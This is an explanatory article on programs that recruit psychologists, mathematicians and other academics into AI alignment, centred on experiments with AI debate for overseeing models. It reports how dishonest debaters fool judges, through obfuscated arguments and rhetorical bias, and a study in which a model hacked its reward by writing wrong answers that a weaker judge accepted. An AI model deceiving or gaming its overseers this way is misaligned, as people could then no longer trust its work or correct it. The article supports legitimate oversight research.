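# Fellowships, grants and workshops that bring researchers from other fields into AI alignment

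## What these programs are and what they are meant to achieve

Since about 2019, nonprofits, AI companies, philanthropic funders and the British government have run programs to bring people from outside machine learning into AI alignment research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The recruits are philosophers, physicists, biologists, economists, mathematicians and psychologists. Their reputations and job prospects still lie in their home fields, the disciplines that trained them. Some programs pay a fellow for a few months of full-time research under a mentor, an experienced alignment researcher who advises on the project. Others give grants or hold one-day workshops.

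### A problem that an outsider might help with

Developers train modern AI models partly on human judgment. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training pushes the model toward more answers like those. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The judges may choose the tidier program, or the one with the more confident explanation, and training then rewards tidiness and confidence. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how to reward the right behavior when people cannot efficiently judge it.

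One proposed remedy is debate, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains with a question about where to go on vacation. One AI system argues for Alaska and another for Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveler can check a claim about passports, even though they could never survey every destination. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent, so the most convincing argument will be the true one.

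Whether debate works depends on the judge. A judge with a strong confirmation bias might welcome misleading evidence, and the debaters would learn to supply it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects a judge's errors if the judge is above some threshold of ability and magnifies them otherwise, but they did not know which side of it people fall on. They proposed finding out without machine learning, through debates with people in all three roles, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. In one of their own informal trials, on a question from theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the lying debater because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed. Experimental psychologists have long experience in catching such flaws before collecting data, which suggests why Irving and Askell wanted their help.

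The problem is still open. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually right. The simple protocols tested gave no overall advantage. Seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was false. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), "human approval does not indicate correctness" on the hardest research tasks, so developers must either improve oversight or train the model on easier tasks and predict how it will behave on the hard ones.

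So AI alignment has room for psychologists, but either few have entered the field or developers have used the work of only a few. Seven years after the 2019 appeal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still described their discipline's role in frontier AI as limited.

### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

The judging problem belongs to prosaic alignment, which is work on aligning AI systems built with today's machine-learning methods. Agent foundations is theoretical work in mathematics and philosophy on what agents, goals and decisions are. A typical question is what it would take for an agent with its own goals to let people correct it or switch it off.

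Programs succeed differently depending on a researcher's field and the problem they take up. A decision theorist who turns to agent foundations finds familiar questions and vocabulary, and can make progress within a summer. But a clearer concept of a goal may take years to affect any real AI system, if it ever does, and a funder has little to measure in the meantime. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to the training of neural networks has the opposite problem. A result could matter soon, and an experiment could test it, but the biologist must first learn a good deal of machine learning and work out where the analogy fails. The organizers of PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behavior in natural and social systems, judged that its first cohort split roughly this way. Requiring every fellow to finish a paper in four months would therefore affect these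 two researchers quite differently.

The division does not follow the borders between disciplines. A mathematics post in *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities*, from the organization behind PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt), included work on applying renormalization to neural networks. Physicists use renormalization to relate a system's behavior at different scales. The method is as abstract as those used in agent foundations, but here it is used to study ordinary machine-learning systems.

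### Ideas, careers and links

A program can aim to bring ideas from another field into alignment. It can also aim to help researchers change careers, so that a physicist, for example, becomes an alignment researcher and stays one. A third possible aim is to build lasting links between two communities, so that their members read each other's papers and send each other students.

Organizers state different aims for these programs, but seldom list them together. UK AISI wanted "ideas and tools from different fields", according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants from its Alignment Project. It funded economics professors at Yale and MIT, among others, and did not ask them to leave economics. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants every participant in its residency for established technical people to be able to continue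 in AI research full-time afterwards. Voudouris and colleagues hoped to "crystallise an emerging community" and set aside the last minutes of their workshop to discuss how to keep it going.

One person can serve more than one aim by changing both career and subject. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on helping people rate AI answers, Bridgers (2024) introduced herself as a cognitive scientist who used to study how humans learn to exploit loopholes, such as a child who clears the floor by piling every toy on the bed. By then she was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team.

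Most applicants force a program to choose between its goals. For example, a tenured psychologist who studies how juries weigh expert witnesses might apply with a method of cross-examination that makes mock jurors better at spotting a mistaken expert. She wants to try it on people who judge AI answers. She states in her application that she will return to her university in September. She also sits on the committee that picks the workshops for her field's main conference.

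- A program that wants ideas accepts her. It spends the interview on whether the courtroom finding will carry over, given that jurors can watch a witness's face and a person judging an AI sees only text. Her plans for September hardly matter.
- A program that wants career changes turns her down. The place goes to a postdoc with a thinner proposal, whose contract ends in June and who wants to leave psychology.
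- A program that wants links offers her something other than a fellowship, perhaps money to run a workshop at that conference. It might do so even if her experiment looked weak.

A selection committee that has not decided which outcomes it wants from a program will argue at length over applicants. A year later, it can also cite whichever outcome happened to turn out well as evidence that the program succeeded.

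Some programs are only partly meant to bring researchers into alignment. Anthropic advertises a four-month *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position for people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, mainly "to evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field". AI safety is one of several subjects, and much of the fellows' expertise goes into making Claude more capable in fields such as law or economics, so a philosopher could complete the fellowship without doing any alignment research.

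### Five instruments

Program designers have five main tools. A public appeal is an article explaining why alignment needs a particular discipline. A workshop brings people together to hear talks and compare problems. In a grant call, often known as a request for proposals (RFP), a funder names research topics and invites applications. A mentored fellowship pays for a fixed period of supervised research. A residency is a fixed-term salaried post at a research organization, usually for an established researcher.

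Even programs of the same type vary a good deal in length. The PIBBSS fellowship lasts about three months, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory maintained by one person, lists MATS, the best-known technical fellowship in AI safety, at 12 weeks and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley at five months. Residencies run from six weeks, for the shortest placement at Anthropic, to 24 months, the maximum in a separate MATS residency program. The two right-hand columns below are inferences from such terms rather than findings from a survey of participants.

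| Instrument | Typical length | Cost to the participant's existing career | Degree of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | An hour's reading | None | None |
| Workshop | Half a day to several days | Very little; at the home field's own conference it is ordinary professional work | Low: attendance, perhaps a talk |
| Grant call | Seven months from launch to first awards at the Alignment Project, then the project itself | Small for a researcher who keeps their post, though a department may not value the papers | Moderate: a promised piece of research |
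| Mentored fellowship | Three to five months, usually full-time | A summer or semester away, and fewer papers in the home field | High while it lasts, none afterwards |
| Residency | Six weeks to two years | Leave of absence or resignation, often a move to another city | Highest: some organizers expect residents to stay in the field |

Pay affects who can afford to take part. PIBBSS offers $3,000 a month and housing. Anthropic's residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $29,000 to $42,000 a month. A doctoral student can live on the PIBBSS stipend, but a professor with a mortgage and two children probably cannot. Neither sum makes up for a year without publications in the home field, which matters most to people who do not yet have a permanent post there.

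These efforts also draw on and promote one another. Voudouris and colleagues cited the 2019 appeal when they proposed their half-day workshop, which they planned to end by telling participants about UK AISI's funding.

### Dates, 2019 to 2026

The list gives each program one line and leaves many programs out.

- February 2019: Irving and Askell publish their appeal. Irving and Askell, in *AI safety needs social scientists*, a companion post for OpenAI, add that the company is hiring social scientists full-time.
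- 2022: PIBBSS runs its first fellowship. By mid-2026 it has more than 73 alumni and is recruiting its first winter cohort, for Cape Town.
- Early 2025: Anthropic starts its Fellows Program, four months of mentored empirical research and later the model for its residency.
- July 2025: UK AISI and its partners launch the Alignment Project. The first 60 grants follow on 20 February 2026, but by the latest notice in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* a similar program in 2026 is "unlikely".
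- November 2025: Applications close for a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment, which PIBBSS runs with Iliad, an organization for mathematical work on alignment.
- 2026: The workshop on the cognitive science of alignment joins the program of the Cognitive Science Society's 48th annual meeting, whose proceedings carry *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), its abstract.
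- 16 October 2026: Crawford (2026), in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*, tells readers of a law professors' blog about the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship. They have 12 days to apply.
- 31 October 2026: The winter intake closes for the MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year.
- 22 November 2026: Applications close for the Anthropic Residency.

Most of these entries are less than two years old, so no one can know yet who will still be in alignment research five years on.

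### The trouble with the evidence

Almost everything on record about results comes from the people who ran the programs, which had small cohorts and no control group. It would help a funder most to know the programs' retention and counterfactual effect. Retention is the share of alumni still doing alignment research after a stated time. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Organizers can measure retention if they keep in touch with all alumni, but they mostly have to guess the counterfactual effect.

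Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. This is a useful measure of output but much weaker evidence of the program's effect. Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of applicants, according to an estimate relayed by cleverhack, and people selected this strictly might well have published something anyway. The PIBBSS announcement lists Anthropic, Oxford and Harvard among the places where past fellows have found positions, but doesn't give the number of its 73 fellows who went to each.

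Small cohorts would make retention hard to measure even for a neutral evaluator. If 10 fellows out of a cohort of 20 are still in the field after two years, retention is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. A comparison group helps only if it is large enough. If half of all fellows stayed, against 30% of equally good applicants who just missed a place, that would be a big effect for a summer program. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 93 people in each group, and PIBBSS took four years to reach 73 fellows.

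## Making the case to a particular discipline

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is probably the most useful example of an appeal to a single group of disciplines. It proposed specific experiments, and researchers have been running versions of them ever since.

### The 2019 argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to train models on people's judgments.
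2. Those judgments are often wrong. The answers worth learning are the ones people would give without their biases and with unlimited knowledge and time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.
3. Debate might bring a person's verdict closer to that ideal, but only experiments can show whether people judge debates well enough.
4. The AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so people would have to play their part.
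5. Most AI safety researchers have no training in designing experiments on people. Psychologists and other social scientists do, so alignment needs them before the AI debaters arrive.

Replacing the machines with people made the appeal practical, because a psychologist could start on Monday without learning to train a neural network.

Irving and Askell had already built a small version of the experiment. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge does not see. One debater must tell the truth and the other must lie. They talk to the judge and draw rectangles to show where things are. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In the published example, Red says the animal is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. Red replies that the cat's head would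 then be where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks, Red points out that there would be an edge at that spot, and Blue resigns. The honest player tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel can settle it.

The honest player won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because if a judge asked both players to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, a human liar would stumble where an AI system might not. They also tried debates between experts with a lay judge. In one, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, each debater could quote one true sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. All the judges picked the honest debater.

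Irving and Askell listed nine requirements for a good debate task, some of which conflict. Experimenters need questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions whose answers are unknown. The debaters need to be experts, but most experts have little practice at lying, and a clumsy liar makes debate look safer than it is. They hoped that, if the method worked, researchers could find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified amateurs who forecast world events unusually well.

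### What OpenAI's experiments found

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run the experiments, he recalled in a mid-2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Barnes came from a job as research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the podcast AXRP (2021), and not from a psychology laboratory. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what the team did in the second half of 2019.

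They began roughly as a psychologist might. They planned to show transcripts of short debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and to compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, but when the team switched to very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate, they were unreliable too. The team then replaced the statistical comparisons with a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

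The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. (An ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?) Debaters looked for ways to win dishonestly, and the team changed the rules whenever they found one:

- Liars dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team made each round narrow the debate to one disputed claim.
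- Liars then used vague words and decided later what they had meant. The team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who does not know how the argument has gone since. This is easy with an AI system. With people, the team had to approximate it by using pairs of debaters.

Barnes and Christiano found no rule to stop the next trick, which they called the obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. This is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have factors, though nobody has published them. The liar claims that it has none, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false, but cannot tell which without doing a very hard calculation, and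 so looks to a judge like a critic who has lost. Checking steps at random hardly helps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks ten of them has a 1% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied. The 2019 paper had treated the judge as the main source of uncertainty, but even a careful, unbiased judge can't settle these debates, because the honest debater can't point to a specific flaw. Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

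Irving and Askell had written that a negative result would be important, so in that sense their program worked. It did less to recruit social scientists. Barnes and Christiano wanted to work next on ways to trust what a model has learned from data, which they thought suited machine-learning experiments or theory better than experiments on people. They had also found the flaw by letting clever people try to break the rules, without a control group or significance test. That counts somewhat against the claim that only trained experimenters could do this work.

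### Human debates after OpenAI

Other groups continued to run debate experiments. In experiments from 2022, one- and two-turn debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy on questions about passages they had not read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports longer debates on the same kind of question. Debaters could quote from the text, and judges could ask questions and express uncertainty by giving probabilities instead of a single verdict.

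*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, says the experimenters hired about half of New York University's debate team because they wanted good liars. Student debaters practice arguing for whichever side they are given, the skill Irving and Askell had feared experts would lack. On the one type of task tested, judges did significantly better with two debaters than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with debate.

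### How the argument stands in 2026

AI systems can now act as the debaters, so the original reason for using people has mostly gone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides, with three turns each. But debaters who are bad at lying are still a problem for these experiments, whether they are people or AI systems. The researchers had to tell Claude to keep to its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful may drift toward agreement.

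Human debaters still have some use. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. UK AISI asked in its 2025 agenda for trials with people in cases where models cannot yet carry out a method, including a new test of cross-examination. The 2019 design was once the obvious first experiment but is now only a tool for long or complicated debates.

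In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge and no human verdicts. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also critiqued each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate.

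That is a real challenge to the 2019 argument, but mathematics is a favorable case because Kenton and colleagues had an answer key to show them that debate was working. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, since in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. Without an answer key, somebody has to check the AI judge's verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe, still assumes that human input, real or simulated, rewards correct answers reliably enough. People may make far fewer of the judgments than Irving and Askell expected, but each one could then matter more.

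To measure how well people judge debates, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Individual judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. Groups that took a weighted vote did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%. This result bears on the 2019 question of whether teams judge better than individuals.

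Debate clearly helped these people, but it did not make them good judges. The individual percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If that was the sample, the final score is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The final score is also well below OpenAI's 90%. Some of the AI judges were right about 85% of the time before they read any debate, although they may already have known the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's.

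People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim chosen to anchor the judge. Verdicts moved toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. There was too little data to show which of the four styles was responsible. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect, although a model trained to win debates would also keep whatever rhetoric swayed judges.

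OpenAI's quick, informal trials would have missed an effect of 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues found it by including unmanipulated debates for comparison, registering their hypotheses in advance and recruiting several hundred participants, all routine practices in experimental psychology. So the appeal was right that alignment could use these skills, though they matter more for measuring how judges go wrong than for inventing new rules of debate.

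### Who took up the call

Some cognitive scientists now work on alignment at large organizations, including Bridgers at Google DeepMind and Konstantinos Voudouris on UK AISI's alignment team. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is a research director at UK AISI. Irving took the ideas in his article with him as he moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to UK AISI, so it is hard to separate the article's influence from his own. A funder who pays for an appeal but has nobody to spend years following it up should probably expect less influence.

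The title was also broader than the proposed work. Irving and Askell invited economists, political scientists, neuroscientists and lawyers as well as psychologists, but almost everything they described was an experiment with human participants. A behavioral economist who runs laboratory games would have fitted in easily, but an economic historian drawn in by the title might have found nothing in the paper to work on.

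Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, have since restated the case, with Irving as a co-author. They argue that human judgment enters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, and they name five weak points:

- biased judgments that change with context
- disagreement about values
- limited attention
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
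- the limits of people's expertise when they check an answer

This gives more kinds of social scientists a reason to be interested. For example, anthropologists and political theorists study disagreement about values, but they have little to add on how to cross-examine a debater.

### Appeals to other fields

In October 2025 Irving, by then UK AISI's chief scientist, made a wider appeal in a conference talk, which Lau, Irving and colleagues wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving named complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists who might see structure in the problem that others had missed. He argued that a new angle could make a large difference because all alignment research so far adds up to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches.

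Irving advised the field to write its problems in each discipline's language and to state what each formal version leaves out. His talk partly does this. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard certain computational problems are. Irving offered two for alignment. In "Adversaria", capable systems exploit every gap between what developers asked for and what they meant. In "Basinland", a system that starts close enough to good behavior tends to settle into it. A complexity theorist would recognize the form but would still have no theorem to prove. Lau and colleagues concede that their questions for telling the two worlds apart "may not yet be sharp enough".

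The proposal for *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, the 2026 workshop, is narrower. Its organizers call it a "call to arms" and ask what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how dealing with AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. On the last question, they cite decades of research on how people compare options. For instance, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others someone prefers, which could distort the ratings used to train a model. A psychologist could quickly design a study of this effect, though the organizers left the choice of experiments to the participants.

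### What makes an appeal usable

Researchers who find an appeal persuasive still need to know how to start, so it helps to include a specific problem, a first experiment, and a source of funding for the next step. They also need a result that colleagues in their home field would credit, because those colleagues decide on jobs and promotions.

| Appeal | Named problem | First experiment | Paid next step | Result the home field would credit |
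|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019 | Can people judge debates well enough? | Yes: image debates and expert debates | Full-time jobs at OpenAI | Possible, from debate versions of well-known bias studies |
| UK AISI's cognitive science agenda, 2025 | Systematic errors in human ratings | Yes, several | Alignment Project grants | Yes: how less expert people can supervise more expert ones |
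| Talk by Irving, written up by Lau and colleagues, 2025 | Only in broad terms | No | Alignment Project grants | Possible: theorems about simplified models |
| *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, 2026 | Four broad questions | Left to the participants | UK AISI funding, explained at the workshop | A talk at the field's own conference, but no particular finding |

The entries in the last column are judgments about what a hiring committee might value. Irving and Askell's 2019 paper gave only one paragraph to an experiment that could appeal to such a committee. It builds on a famous study of discrimination, in which economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés that differed in whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate before the decision, to see whether judges would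 reject an argument that rested on a name. A social psychologist could publish the result whichever way it came out, even if no AI company ever used debate. A set of debate rules that survives every attempt to break it would be very useful to OpenAI, but a psychology department might not know how to evaluate it. UK AISI's agenda addresses academic interest more carefully, presenting supervision by the less expert as an interesting problem in its own right and giving representative democracy as an example.

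The jobs and funding that such documents offer go out of date first. The OpenAI jobs depended on the company's plans in 2019, and the Alignment Project is unlikely to run again in 2026. The experiments in both documents are still worth running, but a reader who finds them now has to look elsewhere for funding.

A single page on obfuscated arguments might do more to recruit psychologists than another general appeal. It could explain how a liar can hide an error in a long argument, and ask whether people can learn when to distrust such an argument if a critic says it is flawed but can't say where. In a first experiment, participants would read 20-step arguments, half of them with one planted error, and a critic would object to every one. The experimenter would measure how well participants' confidence in each argument matched whether it was sound. At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50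 each and 50 cents more for a right answer, 400 participants would cost at most $2,000 before platform fees, which many university laboratories could pay without a grant. The finding would also interest people who study juries, since jurors face much the same difficulty when one expert witness says another has made a mistake somewhere.

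## Introducing academics through workshops and theory programs

A mathematician who finds an appeal convincing can test that interest by spending just a few days with people who already work on alignment. The organizer of such an event decides who may come, how long they stay, and whether they mostly hear talks or work on problems together. An event at an alignment venue draws people who are already curious, because they have to travel there on purpose. At a discipline's own conference, an organizer can also reach people who were attending anyway.

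### Open events, invitations and other people's conferences

The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) was free and open to people of any background in 2026, with 300 in-person places given out first come, first served and no limit on online attendance. This policy gives the organizers less control over the mix of attendees, so a physicist with a half-formed idea may not meet anyone who can tell her whether it is worth pursuing.

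FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, chooses who attends its Alignment Workshops, which last a day or two and draw a few hundred people. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, the December 2025 event was held just before NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and combined talks with breakout discussions and one-on-one conversations. That timing makes the trip easier for machine-learning professors than for academics in fields such as biology. Talks at the March 2026 event, listed in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, ranged from international governance to lie-in-wait tests for scheming models and using decision theory to detect hidden messages between AI systems. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a one-day workshop in July with nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organizations.

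These workshops may do more for people who have already entered the field than for those outside it. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026) wrote as a newcomer to the London event. Lim had already come to AI safety through a fellowship, but still found the bar to attend higher than expected. This is one person's experience. FAR.AI and a local group planned the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for 28 September 2026. It was for a narrower audience of academics, from doctoral students to professors, at Harvard, MIT and other universities. It was invite-only, though people could apply for an invitation. FAR.AI does not seem to have published an account of the event.

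Other organizers hold workshops at conferences that researchers in the target field already attend, so the researchers don't have to justify a separate trip to their departments. In June 2026, theoretical computer scientists attending STOC, one of their field's leading conferences, could join a three-day workshop in Salt Lake City called *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*. The workshop's organizers complained that generative AI had developed largely without their field's theory, and they offered questions that a theorist could start on, such as how to trace a model's behavior to its training data.

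A former PIBBSS fellow helped lead a similar event, an AI alignment workshop, at the 2023 conference on artificial life (ALife), a field that studies lifelike behavior in software, robots and chemical systems. The only public record of the workshop seems to be one line in *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024), a review of the 2023 fellowship by the two people who ran it. They credit the workshop with "a host of promising connections of people and ideas" but give no attendance figure and name no project that followed. The lack of detail is a pity, because the method looks inexpensive and easy to copy. An alumnus knows which sessions people in the field attend, and doesn't arrive as a stranger asking them to change careers.

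### Weeks and semesters at theory institutes

The Simons Institute in Berkeley brings theoretical computer scientists together for programs that last a semester or more. Its program on large language models ran through the 2024–25 academic year. IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, helped organize the second half and paid for researchers based in Canada to travel to the workshops. One workshop, on 14–18 April 2025, was about alignment. In IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, the organizers described its flavor as "futuristic" and asked how a superintelligent language model could remain safe. The agenda covered both Bayesian approaches, in which a system tracks its uncertainty over many explanations of the evidence, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns to act for reward.

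Not all of the year's program was about alignment. An earlier workshop in the series, described in IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience*, brought several disciplines together to discuss questions such as how language models' internal representations compare with those of human brains. A cognitive scientist could have attended all week without hearing about oversight. Still, a long program gives visitors time to return to a question after the speaker has left, which a two-day event doesn't.

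Some longer programs are designed for mathematicians. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, ran for six weeks from 3 November 2025. Its organizers thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. In Toronto, Fields Academy, the teaching arm of a mathematics institute, offers a 12-week graduate course in mathematics for AI safety. Students are graded on projects, which they present in the last two weeks. Doctoral students can take the course without leaving their departments, and because it earns credit, they don't need to give their supervisors a special justification.

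### The ILIAD conferences

ILIAD is a yearly conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, held at Lighthaven in Berkeley. The first, from 28 August to 3 September 2024, was an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. The organizers also planned tracks with named leaders, so that participants didn't have to plan the whole week themselves. One track covered computational mechanics, a framework for measuring how much information a process stores about its past. James Crutchfield, who pioneered the framework, was listed as a speaker. Tickets were free, help was available for travel and lodging, and the organizers had to turn applicants away.

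About 120 people came to the conference. In Iliad (2025), a report on its proceedings, the organizers were pleased with the nine workshop papers they had just released but blunt about the delay of more than eight months. They had asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next issue, they aimed to finish within two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an outstanding one. Each reviewer would also write a second abstract for the paper, covering what they would have liked to know before reading it.

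Academics need to know whether their home departments will give them credit for such a paper. The organizers let authors publish the same work elsewhere before or after it appears in the proceedings, but they don't allow simultaneous submission. A mathematician can therefore get comments from alignment researchers and then send the paper to a mathematics journal.

Iliad (2025) announced that the second conference would bring more than 100 people to Lighthaven on 25–29 August 2025, with Crutchfield again on the list. Iliad's *Announcing* gave a target of 150 to 200 people for the third, on 3–7 August 2026.

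### From a residency to a course and a fellowship

Iliad, founded in May 2025, has since moved from conferences into training. Its first training program was a six-week residency, run with PIBBSS, that began in London on 5 January 2026. According to the announcement, reposted as *PIBBSS*, residents received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. They could choose among 35 research directions, from voting theory to the geometry of neural networks, and each resident was to finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them seek another 6 to 24 months of funding from philanthropies or UK AISI. The organizers do not appear to have published how many residents applied for that funding or received it.

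Within months, Iliad replaced the residency with two programs, the Intensive and the Fellowship. Iliad's *Announcing* describes the Intensive as a month-long taught introduction for people strong in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The Fellowship offers three months with a mentor, which Iliad considered enough time for substantial research. Students who do very well in the Intensive may go on to the Fellowship.

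Iliad did not say what had been wrong with the residency. One possible reason is that a resident who needed a month to learn the background would have had two weeks left to write a fundable proposal. Separating the parts also saves money and mentors' time. At the fall 2026 rates in Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), a student on the Intensive receives $5,000 for travel and housing, and a fellow receives $6,000 a month, or about $18,000 in all. Iliad can therefore spend a month assessing three students for less than the allowance of one fellow who turns out to be unsuited to research.

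The dates have not always allowed this. Applications for the fall Fellowship closed on 27 July, two weeks before the August Intensive began, so August's students had to apply before anyone had seen their work. September's students started the Intensive on the same day the fellows started. Iliad later added Fellowships starting in October, November and December, which gave some of these students another chance.

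#### What the Intensive teaches

The course runs from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, with roughly one topic a day. Iliad counts about six and a half hours of learning in each day and compares the program with ARENA, a well-known course in alignment engineering, but with "more math and less coding". In May 2026 it released the materials that some 20 contributors had prepared for the first cohort. Iliad groups them into five clusters:

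- Alignment: what developers should aim for, how they currently train models, and what a model can learn from human preferences.
- Learning: why neural networks work as well as they do, and which training examples cause which behavior.
- Interpretability: how to find out what a trained network represents internally.
- Agency: reinforcement learning, idealized agents and agent foundations.
- Safety guarantees and their limits: debate, hidden messages and backdoors, and proofs about what a network will do.

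Singular learning theory, one of the topics in the learning cluster, is an area where mathematicians might be able to use what they already know. It applies algebraic geometry to the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can compute nearly the same function. A formula due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe gives a region of possible settings a score of, to a first approximation, *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error on each, and *λ* is smaller for structurally simpler solutions. Bayesian inference favors the region with the lowest score. If a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a *λ* of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.49 and a *λ* of 50, the simple solution has the lower score until there are about 43,000 examples, after which the complicated one's better fit outweighs its complexity. A geometer can work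 on calculating *λ* before knowing much about language models, though using it to make a model safer is a much harder problem.

On the reinforcement learning day, students could either prove the standard theorems or program agents that move around a small grid. The choice makes sense for a mixed group, since a physicist who codes every day and a logician who never does would be bored by different parts of the same lesson.

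Publishing the materials also let readers suggest corrections. One commenter objected to the claim that an agent that reliably avoids trades that leave it strictly worse off must act as if it had consistent preferences, which a utility function could represent. The commenter had argued against this claim in an earlier post and was surprised that the course did not cite that post. A newcomer without a background in decision theory could easily have taken the claim as settled.

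#### Growth, and plans for 2027

The first cohort had 16 people from 40 applicants. In an August 2026 recruitment post, Iliad (2026) put the next two cohorts at about 15 and 37 people and said applications per cohort had risen tenfold between April and September, which would mean roughly 400. Participants mostly recommended the course, though the teaching was uneven and some doubted the choice of topics. Iliad's director of education admitted that the staff had written almost every module of the first course no more than two days before teaching it, and had often arranged topics around teachers' schedules instead of in the best order for learning. The director wrote in the recruitment post that novelty and outreach probably explained most of the praise and interest.

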